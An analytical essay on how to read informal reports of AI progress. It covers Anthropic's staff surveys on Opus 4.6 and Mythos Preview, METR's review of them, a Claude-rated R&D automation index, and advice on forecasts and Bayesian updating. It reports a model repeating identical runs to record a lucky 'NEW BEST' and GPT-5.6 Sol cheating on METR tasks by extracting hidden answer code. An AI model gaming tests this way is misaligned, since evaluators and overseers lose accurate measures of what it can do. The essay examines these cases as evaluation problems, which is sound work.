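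The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 was the AI Safety Level that Anthropic was trying to rule out. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object in principle to stating the survey's purpose, but thought the wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

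METR was probably right to call the sample size a minor problem. If the 16 had been a random sample, five positive answers would be consistent with anything from about 11% to 59% of the staff giving one. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't fix the problem that one of the answer options covers everything from 0% to 50%.

METR also objected to what Anthropic inferred from the survey. Even if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully replace a researcher, AI might speed up research dramatically by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic was also using AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

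Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. It relied mainly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. Some of the non-public material Anthropic sent, including examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed towards low risk.

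Months of public use can reassure a reviewer in May, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided in February whether to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the conclusion but doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds for it at the time.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it made no redactions. METR says it wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

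### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reports a survey of 18 people about the model. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months' work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened in February, but this time it left the answers as they were.

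This makes it possible to compare the first answers about both models:

| | Opus 4.6, February | Mythos Preview, April |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Could become one within three months | 3 ("likely") | 4 (a 50% chance) |
| Followed up | All five of these | Nobody |
| Reported gain in productivity | Median of 2 times | Geometric mean of about 4 times |

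Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. When outside testers gave both models an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights and Opus 4.6 found two. Yet when staff were asked whether each model could be a "drop-in replacement", five people answered positively both times, and the second group was slightly larger. Samples this small could hide a real increase, and different people may have answered. Staff may also expect more of a "drop-in replacement" as models improve and the remaining differences stand out. Still, the staff answers didn't reflect a jump in capability that Anthropic could see by other means.

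The question also fitted the company's rules less well than before. Anthropic had adopted a new version of its policy in February, under which a model would cross the threshold if it could substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A model that can't replace a junior researcher clearly can't replace the whole staff, but it might still double the pace of progress. METR had made the same objection to the old threshold.

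For the second part, Anthropic used the survey's productivity estimates. It argued that a fourfold productivity gain for individuals would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, a fourfold gain would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3.

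If a gain of 4 to 10 times would be enough, as Cotra estimates, the same survey answer would put Anthropic close to the threshold. However, her figures are about how much more research gets done, while the staff may have been reporting time saved. The conclusion therefore depended on what the staff meant by "productivity" and on how much labour matters to progress, and surveying more people would not have settled either question.

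The survey of 16 people was a minor part of the case. Anthropic's main stated reason was that it had used Mythos Preview extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, particularly senior ones. This was one person's qualitative judgement, which the Responsible Scaling Officer based on what many employees had said and on watching them work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

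Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's failures to show readers some of what lay behind the judgement. In one, a user asked the model for a technical tutorial, found four errors in it, and kept finding errors after asking twice for a fact-check. In another, the model had been asked to make some code faster. It ended by running about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such measurement as a "NEW BEST". Readers can judge whether a competent junior researcher would do this, but they can't tell how often the model does it, because Anthropic picked the examples to illustrate the model's weaknesses.

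Anthropic also investigated claims by several employees in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is good evidence that early excitement leads people to overestimate what a model has done. But Anthropic admits that it concentrated on positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that staff had underrated. The follow-ups in February had the same bias.

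### How far Anthropic followed the recommendations

METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections on 25 March, two weeks before the Mythos Preview card, and published its review in May, so it would be unfair to expect much change by April. The survey had two more respondents than before, and Anthropic's short account of it doesn't give the wording, the answer options or how long the respondents had used the model.

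Anthropic went further in following METR's advice to look for other evidence. In April it began publishing its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and used it to compare the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The rate had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company drew the line between "recent" and "earlier". Anyone who reads "dramatically faster" would want to see this measurement.

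But the policy is about acceleration caused by AI, and the index can't show what caused an acceleration. Anthropic therefore interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they had done the work without much help from AI. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. So staff impressions still decided the question, which was now why progress had sped up.

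In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave a shorter argument, that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This saves work, but the assessment of Opus 5 can be no sounder than that of Fable 5.

The company's second Risk Report followed in August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. In April it had already expressed less confidence than for any earlier model. It concluded in both February and April that the threshold hadn't been crossed, each time with a stronger warning but no probability. If it had written 95% in February and 80% in April, readers could have seen how quickly its confidence was falling.

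### An index rated by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

This share has clear advantages over the survey. Anthropic can calculate it repeatedly and plot the trend. It describes the work being done, whereas the survey asked people to imagine a model with better tools three months later. It can also show a gradual rise, while the replacement question only recorded whether people were above or below 50%.

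Anthropic points out, however, that its own models produced the ratings, so the judgement of whether Claude led a piece of work has moved from employees to Claude. The low figure for February offers some reassurance. If the same model rated both months by the same standard, applying the label too freely would have raised February's share too. But Claude was writing far more of the company's code by August. A rater could mistake writing most of the code for leading the project, even where a person had made the important decisions, and that error would increase the share over time just as real automation would.

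People can check a model's ratings against their own, as METR did with a model's time estimates for coding work. Anthropic could ask outside researchers to rate a random sample of projects without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed. Readers would also need to know how the index weights different kinds of work. If Claude leads a quarter of all tasks, but mostly the less important ones, those tasks may be worth much less than a quarter of the research.

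### Whether anything better was available

The defence of the February survey is that Anthropic had to decide quickly and its tests had stopped working. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi noted that only two months had passed since the release of Opus 4.5. A new set of week-long research tasks would have taken time to build, and the next model might have passed them. A randomised trial like METR's takes months. Anthropic also argued that watching AI's effect on its own research could be more accurate in the long run than any fixed set of tasks. Its employees knew about weaknesses in the model that a short test with a clear right answer would miss, such as losing track of priorities over a long project.

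A mistake would also have done less harm than it might seem. Opus 4.6 already had the security protections the threshold required, and Anthropic chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to do if it had concluded that the model crossed the threshold. When evidence is this weak, it is sensible to act as if the model might have crossed it. thezvi thought releasing the model was the right decision, even though he believed the process behind it was breaking down.

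The shortage of time justifies using a survey, but it doesn't excuse most of this survey's faults. With a few more hours, Anthropic could have added a "<1%" option, chosen a neutral title and talked to all 16 people instead of five. It could have decided beforehand how many positive answers would change its mind. It could also have reported, with no extra time, that one person hadn't answered.

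## How to write an informal update and how much to learn from one

Authors who notice something a test would miss, as Anthropic's staff did with Opus 4.6, have a good reason to publish an informal update, even if they also make forecasts.

Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, in which he roughly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, contains many of them. He set AI agents to work on two software projects that he thought might take one person 3 to 30 years. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but they tended to stop before trying the harder improvements, and he had to remind them which goals came first and when to clean up their code. A benchmark score would show how far the agents got, but not the help they needed. Kirgis likewise asks whether a model can keep going in an open-ended setting without getting stuck or costing too much. He also passes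 on one user's story of a model that lost to him at tic-tac-toe after working out how to play on an online whiteboard.

Authors can also explain what surprised them and what they had expected instead. Greenblatt had expected AI to advance a bit more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. When Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations, he gave it little weight, since some models are bound to be bigger jumps than others. He changed his mind when Opus 4.6 beat them as well. Readers who had already expected that much from Opus 4.6 have less reason to change their forecast than Greenblatt did, but they couldn't know this if he had reported only his new probability.

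Greenblatt also proposed a mechanism. An AI can write tests for a piece of software and then keep changing the code until it passes, so its mistakes seldom ruin the project. This works only if the tests are easy to run and the work divides into small steps. On other tasks, the AI's poor judgement does more damage. An explanation like this helps readers form expectations about tasks he never mentions.

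METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its benchmark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This fits Greenblatt's explanation, but he deserves only modest credit because many people already thought AI's judgement lagged behind its coding.

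### When a measurement fails

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the METR report on those new tasks, warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had run into this in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

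| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and each way of counting the attempts has a flaw. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out means METR has no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

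Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Even the comparison with Opus 4.6 is imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours and quotes a METR researcher calling that measurement "extremely noisy".

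METR still gave its impression of the model. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, so it didn't think the model could fully automate AI research. METR gave no probability and no test for "significantly", but its impression was more useful than picking one of the three numbers.

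Readers can also see what the impression is based on, including the awkward details. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR wrote that this review hadn't changed METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It also wrote that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

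### What to put in an update

The labels that bloggers have used since 2011 mostly cover confidence and effort. Someone writing about AI progress should include more than that:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The date, and the date of the latest evidence considered | A model released the following week may overturn the view |
| Which systems the author used, and for how long | People can run the same model with different software around it and get different results |
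| Whether the evidence is first-hand or reported | Readers can look up a published report, but not what the author saw |
| What the author expected before | "Faster than expected" means little without the expectation |
| The size of the change | Moving from 15% to 16% and from 15% to 30% are both "shorter timelines" |
| Confidence and resilience | Someone deciding whether to wait needs to know how far the estimate could move |
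| Whether this is an independent impression | Readers may otherwise count a colleague's evidence twice |
| Any stake in the matter | Readers have to judge whether the author would have made the claim anyway |
| What would reverse the view | Readers know what to watch for, and the author can't easily explain it away later |

Few authors need all nine for a short post, but the ones about confidence are easy to get wrong. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier but that they felt "somewhat more confident". This was because their model had previously relied on METR's time horizons, and they now had two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

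In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human ones working without AI. Twelve weeks later, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. One surprising report from METR had prompted the change. Writing "one surprising report could bring our dates forward by a year" instead of "somewhat more confident" would have told readers that this could happen.

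The November post had a better label. The forecasters said that they were publishing quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors but these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. So readers knew to be more careful with the details than with the overall direction. The forecasters also asked for corrections.

Authors should put the hedge inside the sentence that people are likely to quote, because people and software often copy a claim without the note above it. Formatting can also separate a claim from its hedge. In the November post, the forecasters wrote that if METR is right, AI's own contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, but they bolded the conclusion and left "If they're right" in ordinary type. They also bolded their forecast for 2027 but not the condition right after it about a deliberate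 slowdown. Someone skimming the post would read both claims without their conditions. *Epistemic status* advises very uncertain authors to state their uncertainty repeatedly in the body of a post, and suggests separate notes for sections that deserve different amounts of trust.

When authors change their minds, they should leave the old claim in place and add a dated note. The AI Futures Project did this when it raised its grade for *AI 2027* from 65% to about 75%. If it had simply replaced the number, readers who had already quoted 65% would have seemed to misquote it, and nobody could have seen which way the group's assessment had moved.

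### From an impression to two forecasts

Suppose that Nora, an invented engineer at a payments company, wants to write that coding agents feel far better than in spring. Readers couldn't tell which agents she means, what they are better at or how she knows. She works through the table and writes this instead:

> As of 25 November 2026, I'd guess that the share of medium-sized jobs on our payments code that coding agents finish without my help has about doubled since April. I used Claude Opus 4.6 in spring, and have used Claude Opus 5.5 most working days since October. This covers work up to 20 November, and I haven't kept count. In April they managed perhaps one job in three. I expected two in five by now, and it feels like two in three. I'm about 75% sure that most of the change comes from the agents rather than from better instructions on my part, but a day with our records could move that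 by 20 points. I formed this view before reading anyone else's. My employer doesn't sell AI, but I asked for the budget for these tools. I'd drop the claim if our records showed a rise of less than 10 points.

Her guess is plausible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But the rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. An engineer who mostly writes serving code could honestly report that agents still aren't much use.

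Nora then adds two forecasts:

- 70% that the share of agent jobs her team accepts without human edits will be at least 15 percentage points higher in January 2027 than in April 2026. A colleague will pick out the jobs worth two to four hours of human work from their descriptions, with the dates hidden, and count them by 15 February. If either month has fewer than 30 such jobs, the forecast is void.
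- 65% that OpenAI will report a success rate of at least 60% on two-to-four-hour research tasks for some month from February to April 2027. OpenAI's published figure decides. If it has published none by 30 June, the forecast is void.

The first probability has to allow for luck as well as doubt about the agents. Suppose the agents' true success rate had risen from 40% to 65%. With only 30 jobs in each month, the measured rise would fall short of 15 points about one time in five, so even someone who knew the true rates should give only a 79% chance of measuring a rise of at least 15 points.

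The threshold in the second forecast allows for some slowdown, because a straight line through OpenAI's figures for March and October reaches about 66% in April.

The second forecast also depends on another organisation continuing to publish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it, and a company can stop publishing at any time. If OpenAI stopped because its figures were disappointing, the forecast would count as void rather than wrong. Nora should therefore also say how likely she thinks OpenAI is to publish the figure.

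The forecasts leave out much of what she noticed. Her team's records don't show that she now reads less of the code, or that the agents have started to make different kinds of mistakes. OpenAI's figure is about other people's work. Neither forecast includes her explanation for the change. Once the team knows that "accepted without edits" is the measure, its members may accept code they would otherwise have improved.

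Some of her impression would also take a lot of work to measure. If agents feel better partly because she has stopped worrying that they will break something, she is judging how often they fail badly, which may be one time in a hundred. METR (2026) explained in January that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require people to work together.

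Nora should therefore publish her impression and her forecasts together. If the forecasts turn out to be wrong, readers will have reason to doubt her sense of how much the agents have improved, but her description of the agents' mistakes may still be useful.

### How far a report should move a reader

How much readers should learn from a report depends on which claim it supports. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Over roughly the same period, the company's benchmark scores grew at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The employees' answers are good evidence that they feel much more productive, but weak evidence about the pace of progress, especially since people are often wrong about how much AI helps them.

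Once the claim is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Take a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research has sped up sharply across the industry, which is odds of 3 to 7. An engineer reports that it has, and the reader thinks she was twice as likely to report this if it is true. The odds become 6 to 7, or 46%. The result for several reports depends on where they came from:

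| What the reader hears | Multiply the odds by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 2 | 46% |
| Five independent reports | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 | 93% |
| Five reports that repeat one source | 2 | 46% |
| Five reports that share a source, one of them with separate evidence as well | 2 × 2 = 4 | 63% |
| One report from someone who would have said it either way | 1 | 30% |

The hard part is imagining what the speaker would have said if the claim were false. An executive who announces dramatic progress nearly every quarter might have a 90% chance of doing so when progress sped up and an 80% chance when it didn't. The ratio of those chances is 1.125, so a reader who thought a speed-up was 30% likely should move to about 33%. If the two chances were equal, the announcement would be no evidence, even if it were sincere and correct. A habitual sceptic might have a 20% chance of reporting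 a speed-up that happened and a 4% chance of reporting one that didn't. That ratio is 5, so the sceptic's report would move the same reader from 30% to about 68%.

For the same reason, Zuckerberg's remark to his staff that agents had disappointed him deserves some weight, because he had reorganised his company around them. But he may also have wanted an excuse for the results so far, so it deserves less weight than an admission that didn't benefit him.

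How much readers should learn from a report also depends on how it reached them. Suppose they follow 100 engineers, each with a 10% chance of posting about a huge jump in a given week if AI progress has sped up and a 5% chance if it hasn't. A post from one engineer picked in advance has a likelihood ratio of 2. But the chance that at least one of the 100 posts is over 99% either way, so readers who hear only about the most excited engineer that week should stay at about 30%. They would learn much more by counting how many of the 100 posted.

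After METR reported in November on the acceleration at Anthropic, several well-known people moved to shorter timelines within days. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* covers the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, among others. To the extent that they were reacting to the report, their shifts add no evidence beyond METR's. Their arguments about what the report implies may still be worth reading, because an argument can be good without new observations. Anthropic's redactions also meant that few of them could check METR's conclusion. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

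thezvi complained that many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing rapid progress inside their companies. What, he asked, had they expected such a report to find? Someone who already thought that a sharp speed-up was 80% likely would reach only 89% after evidence that takes others from 30% to 46%, so he had less reason to move. But people who had discounted the companies' statements weren't necessarily making a mistake. If they thought that the companies would have said much the same anyway, they could reasonably wait for an outsider to look at the data.

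Reports that disagree can share a source too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on real work than benchmarks imply. It finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. OpenAI's post stresses how much its agents' success rates have risen. Insofar as both rely on OpenAI's internal records, they aren't two independent sources that cancel out. Success rates can double while the tasks that agents complete reliably are still short, so readers have to decide which reading of the records bears on their question.

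### When to hold back

Authors can apply the same test to themselves. Nora might enjoy using agents, or have followers who like good news. If she would therefore have written that agents feel far better even after a disappointing autumn, readers will learn nothing about agents from her post. If she had only read METR's report and found it alarming, linking to the report would be more useful than posting an impression based on it.

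Sometimes only part of an update should stay private. Greenblatt tested AI agents on finding and exploiting security holes and reported that they were quite good at it, but he kept the exact results private. This makes his judgement harder for readers to check, but it also keeps the details from attackers.

A forecast should replace an impression when somebody has to act on a threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. A forecast is also better when the claim can be checked against a figure that will be published anyway, as when an author expects a higher score on a particular benchmark next quarter. If an author has already written twice that progress is speeding up dramatically, the third update should include a number and a date, because readers can't check the first two claims.
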